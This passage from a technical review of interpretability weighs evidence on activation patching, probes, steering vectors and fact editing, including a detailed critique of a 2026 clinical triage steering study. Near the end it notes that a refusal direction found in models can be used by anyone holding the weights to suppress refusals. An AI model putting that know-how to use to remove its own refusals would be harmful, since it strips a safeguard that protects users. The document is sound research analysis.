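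Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using the sentences about Mary and John. Earlier work had found that the MLP at layer 8 contributed little to this task. They searched it anyway with distributed alignment search, a method that adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the model's answer as intended. They did the same in the residual stream. Their main measure was the share of the model's lead for the correct name that a patch removed, where anything above 100% means that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name:

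| What they patched | MLP at layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that feeds into the task | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. They argue that dormant routes may also explain why a well-known method for editing facts works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

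Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend distributed alignment search, which members of their group developed. They object that the test for an illusion also rejects the tiny network's third unit, which the network actually uses to compute its output. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a part that has no effect on the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that affects it, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the second part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which keeps only 20% of the effect.

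This result depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, and the patch then gives 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but the arithmetic shows that it weakens it. Rescaling still doesn't fix the test, because the misleading direction has the same second part after rescaling and so passes too. We can't tell from the tiny network whether the test works, so the argument has to rest on GPT-2.

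Wu and colleagues also object to the word "illusion". A network that computes x − x + x copies its input in two ways, and they see no reason to call one of them unreal. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the tiny network's hidden layer would make the misleading direction the faithful one, but reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix numbers from separate components. Their argument therefore depends on treating an MLP as a real unit of the computation, which seems reasonable for a claim that the information is in that MLP.

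The two groups agree on the main measurements. Patching the MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in 4.2% of cases, and Wu and colleagues found 4% when they repeated the experiment, compared with 70% for the residual stream. Wu and colleagues regard 4% as a failure to find anything. They also criticise measuring the correct name's lead over the wrong one, because a fall in the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the lead without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually supply such a signal, and that three components with this much influence would change the answer.

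The low figure suggests that this direction would mislead few researchers, because anyone counting changed answers would discard it. In a second experiment, on facts such as the Eiffel Tower's location, the patches did change the answers. But Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues expect such directions to fail on any other pair. Researchers can guard against both problems by testing a direction on new examples and comparing the effect of patching it with the effect of patching the whole component.

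A developer who only wants to change the triage model's replies might accept a dormant route if it worked reliably. But the developer would still be wrong to tell the clinic that the model normally detects danger there.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even when a patch acts on something the model uses, more than one explanation may fit the result. For example, a network could compute "exactly one of A and B is true" as "A or B, but not both", or it could compute "A without B" and "B without A" separately and accept either. Both procedures give the same answer for every input, so a researcher can distinguish them only by their intermediate steps.

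Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the standard criteria identify a unique explanation. They trained networks on Boolean functions and kept the networks small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. Several circuits (subsets of a network's components) reproduced the behaviour of the same network, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from the algorithms instead, more than one passed the causal tests, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the network.

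The search was exhaustive, so a better search wouldn't have removed the ambiguity. The experiment can't show how severe the problem is in a large language model, which has far more components to choose from but also far more behaviour to explain. Barez and colleagues cite a related 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues, who found that researchers can match an algorithm to any network, including one with random weights, if they allow a complicated enough mapping between the algorithm and the network's activations.

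### Whether an approximate explanation is enough

Many researchers would reply that they don't need a unique explanation if the one they have predicts the model's behaviour well. Interchange intervention accuracy is already compatible with this view. Wu and colleagues say that 100% is uncommon in practice, and that a higher score justifies more confidence in using the algorithm as a stand-in for the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should judge interpretability by its results on well-chosen practical tasks. One success is that concepts researchers extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters play better.

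Joshi and colleagues accept that this may be enough for exploratory work, but they doubt that the results will carry over to new conditions. Edits to a model's knowledge, for instance, can fail when someone paraphrases the question. They think success on a practical task supports a wider claim only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on that task but fail in deployment.

Not every purpose requires a unique explanation. To flag emergencies, a developer only needs to know where the line between emergencies and other messages falls. Steering may require the right group of related directions, and editing one piece of knowledge requires separating it from everything else. The pragmatic reply is therefore strongest for monitoring and weakest for precise changes to a model. For example, the two ways of computing "exactly one of A and B" predict the same outputs, but only the first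 has a step that detects "both", so only the first would change if that step were deleted.

For prediction, the choice between explanations matters only if they predict different replies to inputs the system will receive. Suppose one explanation of the triage model is that it responds to signs of an allergic reaction, and another is that it responds to swelling after new tablets. Both predict the same replies on the test set if every allergic reaction in it follows new tablets, but they predict different replies to a patient whose lips swell after a bee sting. A developer who has thought of both explanations can write a message like that patient's and test the model on it. In networks as small as those of Méloux and colleagues, researchers can list all the remaining explanations and look for such cases. No one can do this for a model with seven billion parameters, so the clinic may first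 encounter such a case in a real patient's message.

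## A clinical triage test: accurate probes, few corrected errors

In March 2026, Basu and colleagues published a triage test that concerns almost exactly the invented clinic's problem. They tested whether researchers who can read a hazard from a language model's activations can use that information to correct the model's reply. They tried four methods on two models and concluded, in the paper's title, that mechanistic methods "cannot correct language model errors despite near-perfect internal representations".

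### The cases and the scoring

One of the researchers, a physician, wrote half of the 400 cases. The other half were anonymised messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians independently labelled every case as hazardous or benign and resolved disagreements by consensus.

| Source | Hazards | Benign | Share hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
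| Written by a physician | 132 | 68 | 66% |
| Real messages | 12 | 188 | 6% |
| Total | 144 | 256 | 36% |

"Hazard" covered more than emergencies. The physician's cases included six of anaphylaxis, along with 16 about taking prescriptions properly and 21 about privacy. The prompt described the model as a triage assistant, said that a care coordinator had shared a patient's message, and instructed the model to recommend an action if it found a hazard. A program then searched the reply for phrases such as "ambulance", "call your doctor" and "same day", and counted any match as a detection.

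The instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the models tested, detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1% sensitivity) and raised 40 false alarms on the 256 benign cases (84.4% specificity). On the real messages alone, it detected 3 of 12 hazards and raised 18 false alarms.

The other was Steerling-8B, a concept bottleneck model from Guide Labs. Such a model passes its computation through units trained to represent named concepts, so an engineer can look up a concept and change its value. Steerling detected 51 hazards (35.4%) and flagged 78 benign cases (30.5%), so its replies barely depended on whether there was a hazard.

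Basu and colleagues then trained a probe at each of Qwen's 28 layers, using five-fold cross-validation. The best probe, at layer 23, had an AUROC of 0.982 (95% interval 0.968 to 0.993). They call the difference between 98.2% and 45.1% a 53-point "knowledge-action gap".

### Four attempts to correct the replies

For concept steering, the researchers chose the 20 Steerling concepts for each case whose values differed most between the hazards Steerling had detected and those it had missed, excluding the case itself from the comparison. They then fixed these concepts at values between 0 and 1, or at a level near the top of the range for detected hazards.

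For SAE steering, they trained a new sparse autoencoder on Qwen's layer 14. After correcting for multiple tests, they found that 3,695 of the autoencoder's 16,384 features were associated with hazards. They fixed the top 20 features at their average level in detected hazards, and then at twice that level.

The third method began with the logit lens, which uses the model's last step to turn activations from earlier layers into next-token probabilities. The researchers checked how highly words such as "911" and "ambulance" ranked at each layer, and found the clearest difference between detected and missed hazards at layer 22. They steered Qwen at that layer with the average activation for detected hazards minus the average for missed ones, scaled to length 1. They call this activation patching, although they didn't copy an activation from another run.

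The fourth method applied the same formula at layer 23. The paper calls the result a truthfulness separator vector, though it was computed from detected and missed hazards, with no measure of truthfulness.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steerling, physician-written cases** | | | |
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
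| Hazard concepts set high | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | −5 |
| Control: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| **Qwen, all cases** | | | |
| SAE features, either level | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Control: random SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Layer 22 vector, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Layer 22 vector, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
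| Control: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Separator vector, strength 5 | not given | not given | +10 |
| Control: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |
| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Control: random direction, strength 10 | not run | not run | not run |

The separator vector at strength 10 gave the best result, which would raise Qwen's sensitivity from 45.1% to 55.6%. It left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected.

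Basu and colleagues conclude that oversight offers weaker guarantees than people commonly assume if it relies on someone monitoring a model's internals and correcting its errors. They believe their probes let them understand what the model represents, but that current methods can't reliably use that understanding to correct a model while it is running. They want regulators to require evidence of correction instead of assuming that transparency provides it. The gap between understanding and correction, they suggest, may be a fundamental property of models that generate text one token at a time. They add that retraining might work better, or that the probe could flag cases for a person to review.

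### How large the gap is

The 53-point figure subtracts a sensitivity from an AUROC. Sensitivity describes one cut-off, while AUROC summarises how well a score ranks cases across all possible cut-offs. The two can be put on the same scale, because for a classifier that only answers yes or no,

AUROC = (sensitivity + specificity)/2

Qwen's replies score (0.451 + 0.844)/2, or about 0.65, against the probe's 0.98. The probe's accuracy was 96.25%, so it misclassified 15 of the 400 cases. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, its sensitivity would be 129/144, or 89.6%, which is 44 points higher than Qwen's. The mismatched units therefore make little difference.

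The scoring makes a bigger difference. Qwen often wrote something like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which is a natural way to address a care coordinator, but the scoring program searched for "call your doctor". It would also have missed "contact doctor", an action the prompt gave as an example. When Basu and colleagues refined the list of phrases, Qwen's sensitivity rose to 72.9%, or 105 of 144 hazards, which shrinks the probe's advantage to between 17 and 27 points. A broader list can also flag more benign cases. Steerling's false alarms rose from 78 to 85 with the refined list.

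The probe also had the advantage of learning from about 320 labelled cases what these physicians counted as a hazard, while Qwen had only a short prompt. Qwen might have represented everything relevant about a privacy complaint without having the information needed to predict that the physicians wanted it escalated. Part of the remaining gap may therefore come from comparing a classifier trained for the task with a model that wasn't. Giving Qwen some labelled examples would have made the comparison fairer.

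### What the probe may have learned

The physician wrote most of the hazard cases, and most of the benign cases came from real patients. A classifier that recognised only a case's source and called every physician-written case a hazard would have a sensitivity of 132/144 (91.7%) and a specificity of 188/256 (73.4%). By the formula above, its AUROC would be 0.83, so it would easily beat Qwen's replies without containing any medical information.

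The paper and its appendix give no AUROC within each source, but the overall figure sets limits on what the two could be. AUROC compares every hazard with every benign case, which makes 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs. At layer 23 the unrounded value was 0.9816, so the probe put about 680 pairs in the wrong order. Only 132 × 68 = 8,976 pairs consist of two physician-written cases. If all the errors fell there, the AUROC within that group would still be 1 − 680/8,976, or 0.92. The same calculation for the 12 × 188 = 2,256 pairs of real messages gives a minimum of only 0.70. (Both limits assume that the researchers calculated the AUROC over all the cases together.)

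The probe separated hazards from benign cases well among those the physician wrote, so it did more than recognise the source. Its performance on real messages could be anywhere from mediocre to excellent, and with 12 hazards even a direct measurement would be imprecise.

The layer-by-layer results also raise doubt about what the probes detect. The AUROC was already 0.964 at the first layer in the appendix, and another 23 layers added less than 0.02. The probes used the average of the activations at all positions in the input, which early in the network is little more than a record of the words in the message. The study included neither a simple word counter nor a copy of Qwen with random weights for comparison, so "the model knows" may mean little more than that hazardous messages contain different words.

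### Whether the steering was a fair test

The researchers steered Qwen along the separator vector, which points from missed hazards to detected ones, and never along the hazard direction, which separates hazards from benign cases. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.50, so a step of length 10 along the separator vector moves the activation only 5 along the hazard direction. The steering also changed only the last position, where the hazard information may not have been available in the same form as in the whole-input average that the probe read.

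The scoring problem also affects the vector. Qwen's misses fall from 79 to 39 under the refined list of phrases, so about half of the "missed" hazards used to build the vector were cases in which Qwen had recommended action in different words. The vector may partly represent the difference between "call your doctor" and "contact the patient's provider", and some of the 19 corrections may be changes of phrasing. Basu and colleagues argue that the scoring doesn't bias their estimates because it applied equally before and after steering, but it also determined which cases went into each average.

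The paper mentions no held-out cases for the vector. As far as one can tell, the researchers computed it from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it. This matters for a striking claim, that the model "knows that it knows". Their evidence is that the vector separates detected from missed hazards with an AUROC of 0.814, and that the two groups' averages lie 0.97 standard deviations apart. Suppose there were no real difference between the groups, and activations varied equally in k independent directions. The vector would still separate the cases that produced it by roughly

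√(k(1/65 + 1/79)) standard deviations

This reaches 0.97 when k is about 34, and Qwen's activations have 3,584 dimensions. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so we can't use the formula to determine how much of the separation is spurious, but we could with a test on new cases.

Testing on the same cases should, if anything, make the steering look more effective than it is. This weakens the claim that the vector could correct a quarter of errors in practice, but not the claim that it fails to correct most of them.

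Without a control at strength 10, we can't tell whether the direction or the size of the push produced the 15-case gain. At strength 5, the separator vector gained 10 cases while a random one lost 6, which suggests that the direction matters. But the researchers appear to have tried only one random direction, and under the formula for comparing a real network with random ones, a single comparison can't give a p-value below (1 + 0)/(1 + 1), or 0.5. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026), a study of models that use software tools, illustrates the risk of relying on one random vector. On Llama 3.1 8B, 5 of 20 random vectors did at least as well as the chosen one, although the chosen direction passed the test on five of the seven models. In the triage test, the separator vector was still improving at the highest strength tried, so a stronger push might have corrected more errors.

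A change in decoding may explain some of the small effects. The researchers sampled Qwen's original replies at random but generated its steered replies with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. They kept the original split into 79 missed and 65 detected hazards, and the paper gives no unsteered greedy results. Switching the decoding method can change a reply without any steering, which might explain why every vector at strength 1, including the random one, corrected exactly as many cases as it lost.

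The paper doesn't report false alarms under steering, which is its most serious omission for a clinic. Before steering, Qwen left 216 benign cases unflagged. If the vector made it flag a tenth of them, it would add about 22 false alarms, against a net gain of 15 detected hazards. A vector that pushes Qwen towards recommending action could easily do this. Without the false alarm figures, the study's best result can't count as control.

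Basu and colleagues suggest the results were modest because hazard information is spread across many directions and several independent factors determine whether the model acts on it. This is plausible, but the logit lens gives it little support. They note that hazard words never came near the top of Qwen's predictions, averaging about 13,000th out of 152,064 at the last layer even for detected hazards. They applied the lens at the position just before the reply, where the model predicts the reply's first word, and few good replies begin with a hazard word such as "ambulance".

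### The zeros in the SAE experiment

Basu and colleagues attribute the SAE's complete lack of effect to compensation, suggesting that later layers absorbed or overwrote the change at layer 14. That can happen in transformers, but the SAE itself gives reason to doubt this explanation. They trained it on 62,662 activations, fewer than four per feature, all from the 400 cases. On average, 1,455 features were active at once, about 40% as many as the 3,584 numbers they were meant to simplify, so fixing 20 features may have changed very little.

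The researchers write that they built their own SAE because none was available for this model. But *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) had already released a set of SAEs for a Qwen model. Neuronpedia, a site that hosts SAEs, lists one from that set for layer 11 of this version of Qwen. It has 131,072 features and was trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text.

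The result is also suspicious because the procedure replaced Qwen's activation with the SAE's reconstruction of it, and an imperfect reconstruction would normally alter some replies by itself. The researchers recorded no gains or losses at the normal level, at double that level, or with random features. Replies might have changed without gaining or losing one of the listed phrases, but the paper also reports "exactly zero change in any model output". If the text was identical, the likeliest explanation is that the edit never reached the model's computation, perhaps because of a software error. A positive control, such as an edit already known to change Qwen's behaviour, would have shown whether edits were reaching it. Without one, the result doesn't support any conclusion about SAEs in general, or about compensation.

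### The concept model

Steerling was a poor choice for testing whether steering can repair triage, because it was hardly doing triage before it was steered. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, describes it as a base model, meaning that Guide Labs hadn't trained it to follow instructions. The researchers also didn't train a probe on its activations, so the study doesn't show that it had knowledge to act on.

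The controls suggest that the failure was general disruption. If an intervention only made Steerling answer again without regard to its earlier reply, Steerling would flag about the same share of the hazards it had missed as of those it had detected. Setting random concepts to zero came close to this. Steerling then flagged 31% of the hazards it had missed and 38% of those it had detected, having originally flagged 36% of the two groups combined.

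Basu and colleagues blame the sparsity of the concept layer. They found that 99.92% of concept values were below 0.01 and inferred that the concepts contribute negligibly to the model's computation. But the layer has 33,732 concepts, so the remaining 0.08% is about 27 per case, and Guide Labs' *Steerling*, the model's software documentation, describes a design that uses only the top few concepts at a time. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the concept module supplies over 84% of the contribution to each token. Both claims about the concepts' contribution could be partly right, since the module also contains 101,196 concepts without human labels, which the triage study did not alter.

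Guide Labs has evidence that its steering works for a different task, moving a text towards a topic such as tenancy law. In the developer's own test, Nguyen tried 100 concepts on 20 prompts each and had another language model grade the results. The average score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while the score for text quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. Steering a model to talk about emergencies is an easier task than getting it to recognise which patients need emergency care.

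### Follow-up studies

As of October 2026, no rerun of the 400 cases appears to have been published. The closest follow-up, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026), used 1,273 medical exam questions with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It targeted errors where the model usually answers correctly but sometimes goes wrong during long reasoning. None of 29 steering set-ups on Llama reliably improved accuracy. One typical result was a change of −0.2 percentage points (95% interval −2.8 to +2.4).

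Liu avoided several of the triage study's problems. One of the set-ups steered along the probe's own direction, and a positive control, which used the same code to change how often the model refused requests, worked as expected. When Liu reran three conditions and examined the full text, steering had changed 38–56% of the answers, so the edits affected the model's output but didn't make it more accurate. However, the probe was weak. It identified these errors with 71.6% accuracy, when always guessing the more common class would have scored 66.7%, so it isn't very surprising that steering failed to correct them. A small neural network trained to edit the activations did slightly better, correcting 140 answers and making 104 correct ones wrong, which suggests that some of the failure came from using fixed directions rather than from intervening inside the model in general.

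Two other studies found similarly weak effects. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), removing or steering SAE features changed at most 2 of 60 triage predictions, but those features concerned the format of the question, not the hazard. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), targeted steering produced the intended action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction.

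### What survives

The triage study supports two fairly narrow claims about Qwen. A probe trained on its activations sorted the physician-written cases well, and probably better than Qwen's own replies did, even under the refined scoring. One method of steering Qwen, at the strengths tested, left most of the recorded misses uncorrected. The study doesn't show that Qwen had identified which patients were in danger and then failed to act. In Steerling, changing the selected concepts helped no more than changing random ones.

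The title's "cannot" is too strong for interpretability in general, because the evidence comes from one task and two models of about eight billion parameters or fewer. Two of the four methods were nearly identical, and a third may never have taken effect. The appeal to a fundamental property of models that write one token at a time is even weaker, because Guide Labs describes Steerling as non-autoregressive, meaning that it fills in tokens in order of confidence rather than from left to right.

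In this study, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.98, but a reasonable attempt to steer the same model left three quarters of its recorded errors uncorrected. The clinic's developer therefore can't use a probe score, however high, as evidence that the model can be repaired. To show that, the developer would have to steer the model on new messages, including benign ones, and count the errors that remain.

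## Whether internal findings make steering and editing reliable

The triage study was too flawed for its weak results to settle much about steering in general. Other researchers have tested steering and editing on hundreds of facts and concepts, often with better controls. Some achieved strong control over a model and others almost none, partly because of the steering formula itself.

### Why a good probe can make a poor steering vector

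Steering adds the same vector to every activation:

h̃ = h + αv

Using the weight vector w of an accurate probe as v may not change the reply as intended. The probe is accurate if w separates two groups of messages, but the reply depends on what the later layers use from the activation, which may be different.

Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first is danger plus anxiety, and the second is anxiety alone. Danger is 2 in an emergency and 0 otherwise, and anxiety is 2 if the message sounds anxious and 0 if it doesn't. The probe uses w = (1, −1), so it subtracts the second number from the first, which leaves danger. The model instead adds the two numbers and recommends an ambulance if the total is above 3.

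| Message | Activation | Probe's score | Model's total | Total after adding 2 × (1, −1) | Total after adding 2 × (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm emergency | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Anxious emergency | (4, 2) | 2 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Calm routine | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Anxious routine | (2, 2) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The probe classifies all four messages correctly, but the model misses the calm emergency and sends the anxious routine patient to hospital. Steering along the probe's direction changes no reply at any strength, because it shifts the two numbers by equal and opposite amounts and leaves their total unchanged. For a push of fixed length, the direction (1, 1) raises the total most, and it is at right angles to the probe's direction. Subtracting the average routine message from the average emergency gives (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0), and adding this vector corrects the model's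 reply to the calm emergency.

Haufe and colleagues described this problem for brain imaging in 2014. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) apply the same point to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Steering LLMs?*. For each feature, an SAE has encoder weights that detect it and decoder weights that write it back into the activation. The encoder weights may also reflect other things, such as the need to cancel out anxiety, so Jørgensen and Hansen treat the decoder weights as the feature's direction and steer with those.

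Averages have their own weakness because they pick up correlated features. If every emergency in the developer's examples sounded anxious and every routine message sounded calm, the difference between the averages would be (4, 2). Adding it to the activation of a calm routine message would produce the activation of an anxious emergency.

In a real network, the later layers also add their own outputs to the steered activation. If one of them responds to the change by adding something close to −αv, it cancels the steering. The hydra effect shows that networks can compensate when researchers disable a component, but it doesn't show how often they undo steering. A larger α may overcome the cancellation, but it can have unwanted effects. In the example, adding 4 × (1, 0) sends all four patients to hospital. In a language model, a large α can also produce an activation unlike any the later layers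 received in training, and the text may get worse.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Editing changes the model's weights, so it doesn't have to be repeated each time the model runs. A natural plan is to find the layer that stores a fact and edit that layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this plan on 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters and 28 layers, already completed correctly.

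They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the vectors for the landmark's name cuts this to 0.001. The researchers then restored the original MLP outputs, five adjacent layers at a time, and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

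tracing effect = (p with restored layers − p with noise)/(p normally − p with noise)

A large effect suggests that those layers carry the fact. Next they edited one layer at a time with ROME, a method that calculates a small change to a single MLP's weights so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

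rewrite score = (p after − p before)/(1 − p before)

Larger tracing effects generally did not predict more successful edits, though they should if tracing is a sound way to choose where to edit. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, which ROME uses by default, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

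ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. This left little variation for tracing to explain, which may have made the test unfair. But Hase and colleagues also tried other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and three other editing methods. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still explained at most another 3.2%.

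"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was stored at the edited layer, although researchers have often used edits to confirm where facts are stored. Tracing did give coarser guidance about which token to edit. It had shown that MLPs matter most at the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. The experiments covered only short factual prompts in English, so they provide little evidence about a behaviour as diffuse as triage.

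A good edit also has to carry over to paraphrases and leave similar subjects alone, and Hase and colleagues scored edits on both. An edit that moves Paris to Sweden should also change the answer to "Paris is situated in", but it should leave Marseille in France. According to Barez and colleagues, ROME and its successor MEMIT substantially damaged models' general abilities, and newer editors such as AlphaEdit and CrispEdit have largely reduced that damage by drawing on findings about how models represent knowledge. Interpretability seems to have made edits less damaging, even though tracing couldn't show which layer to edit.

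Barez and colleagues also describe PISCES, a 2025 method for removing a whole concept, such as biological toxins. It uses an SAE to find features associated with the concept, looks for those features in the MLP weights, and reverses them there. They report that accuracy on the target concept fell to near chance while general abilities were preserved, with less collateral damage than other methods. This is good evidence of control but weaker evidence that the SAE had found the model's real concepts, because Korznikov and colleagues could edit facts equally well through SAEs that they had deliberately handicapped.

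### Averages that hide failures

A steering vector can work on average and still shift a model's behavior the wrong way on many inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested vectors on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as sycophancy, using Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They computed each set's vector in the usual way, as the difference between average activations at the wanted and unwanted answers, and added it at the last position of new questions.

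They varied the strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the model's preference for the wanted answer, which is the difference between the two options' scores before the model converts them to probabilities. The question's steerability is the slope of this preference against strength. For example, if the preference rises from −1 to 2 over the full range, the slope is 1.

In several of the sets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, so the vector made the wanted answer less likely on those questions. An average can easily hide this. If a vector raises the preference by 3 on half the questions and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average gain is 1 and the vector looks effective. In the clinic, such a vector would make "ask a pharmacist" a more likely answer to some emergencies.

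Some of the variation had nothing to do with the trait. In some sets the model was easier to steer when the wanted answer was option B, and in others when it was option A. The researchers had already balanced the answer positions in the examples that produced the vectors, so better balancing wouldn't have removed the bias.

They also changed the prompts by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Most vectors that had worked before still worked, but less well on average, especially in Qwen. The vectors transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This is a problem because developers usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't already show.

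These slopes describe preferences, and a small negative slope may not change the chosen answer. So the share of questions with negative slopes is not the share of replies that steering would ruin. But a developer who reports only the average can't tell the clinic which patients the vector might harm.

A steering vector is the average of many differences between activations on wanted and unwanted examples, and those differences may point in various directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) used cosine similarity to measure how closely the differences lined up with their average, and found that vectors were more reliable when the agreement was high. Vectors were also more reliable when the wanted and unwanted activations formed clearly separate groups. A developer could use both measures to reject a vector before trying it on patients' messages.

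The second finding is compatible with the two-number example, where perfect separation didn't help. Separation can indicate which behaviours are worth trying to steer without showing that the probe's weights are the right vector to add.

### Steering compared with a plain instruction

If a vector improves the triage model's replies, the clinic should ask whether adding "treat facial swelling after a new medicine as an emergency" to the prompt would have improved them as much. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a large benchmark for such comparisons. It uses 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A language model wrote examples for each concept, and each method that needed training could use up to 144 of them.

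In the detection test, a method had to recognise text that contained the concept. In the steering test, it had to make the model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3/(1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

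An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and one with any zero scores 0. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that edits activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a few added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
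| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe and the difference in means were almost equally good at detection, but the difference in means scored more than twice as high at steering. Choosing SAE features that detected the concept better didn't improve steering. A simple word-counting classifier reached an AUROC of 0.914, so good detection here required little insight into the model.

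With every method, stronger steering made answers less relevant to the instruction. At the earlier layers, even the concept score eventually fell as the strength increased. The score for prompting rose from about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma to almost 1.1 on the larger one, while the scores for ReFT-r1 didn't rise.

Wu and colleagues blame part of the SAEs' poor result on the feature labels, which another model had written and which often described single words. Jørgensen and Hansen followed this up in May 2026 by labelling SAE features of Gemma 2 9B based on which ones were active on posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", across 11 Stack Exchange forums. They filtered out rare tags and features with little influence on the output, kept the 50 best matches per forum, and chose a steering strength for each feature.

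On several forums, the steered model scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline. The result held at a layer not used to develop the method, and removing the filter for influence on the output lowered scores only slightly. Steering with a feature that reliably responds to baseball therefore often makes the model talk about baseball. This is better evidence for interpretability than the first round of AxBench results.

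However, the test favored the SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the features that matched a tag well. A clinic needs control over the specific concept it cares about, and the SAE may have no good feature for it. The new labels were also easier, since scores for prompting rose too, and prompting still scored higher than the SAEs.

Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting is a somewhat unfair baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions. That is a reasonable complaint about a scientific comparison, but it shouldn't matter to a clinic, which can use the prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves regard steering as "controlled damage" and more useful for research than for production. In their checklist, Orgad and colleagues now ask interpretability researchers to beat prompting and fine-tuning, to show that the effect holds across settings and random seeds, and to check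 that other capabilities survive.

### Which behaviours respond

The clearest successes involve broad tendencies, such as refusing requests. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues compared a model's activations on requests it refused with those on requests it answered, and found a direction associated with refusal. Barez and colleagues report that intervening on this direction can strongly change how often a model refuses, although the direction and its interpretation vary between models. This is also a weakness, since anyone with access to the weights could use the direction to suppress refusals.

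In 2025, Anthropic researchers published persona vectors, which extend the approach to traits such as sycophancy, malice and a tendency to hallucinate. An automated process derives each vector from a written description of the trait. According to Barez and colleagues, movement along a vector during fine-tuning correlates strongly with changes in the model's character, and applying the vector during fine-tuning limits how much of the trait the model acquires.

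The two-number example suggests why such tendencies are easier to control than triage. If the later layers take a weighted sum r·h of the activation, steering changes it to

r·(h + αv) = r·h + α(r·v)

The last term is the same for every message. Adding (2, 0) raises all four totals by 2, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold for an ambulance from 3 to 1. The anxious routine message still scores above the calm emergency, and no fixed vector can change that order. A fixed vector is fine if the developer wants more refusals or less flattery overall. But steering a triage model has to make an ambulance more likely for some patients and less likely for others.

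A model's layers are nonlinear, so adding the same steering vector can affect messages differently. Tan and colleagues found negative slopes for some messages, meaning that stronger steering made the intended behaviour less likely.

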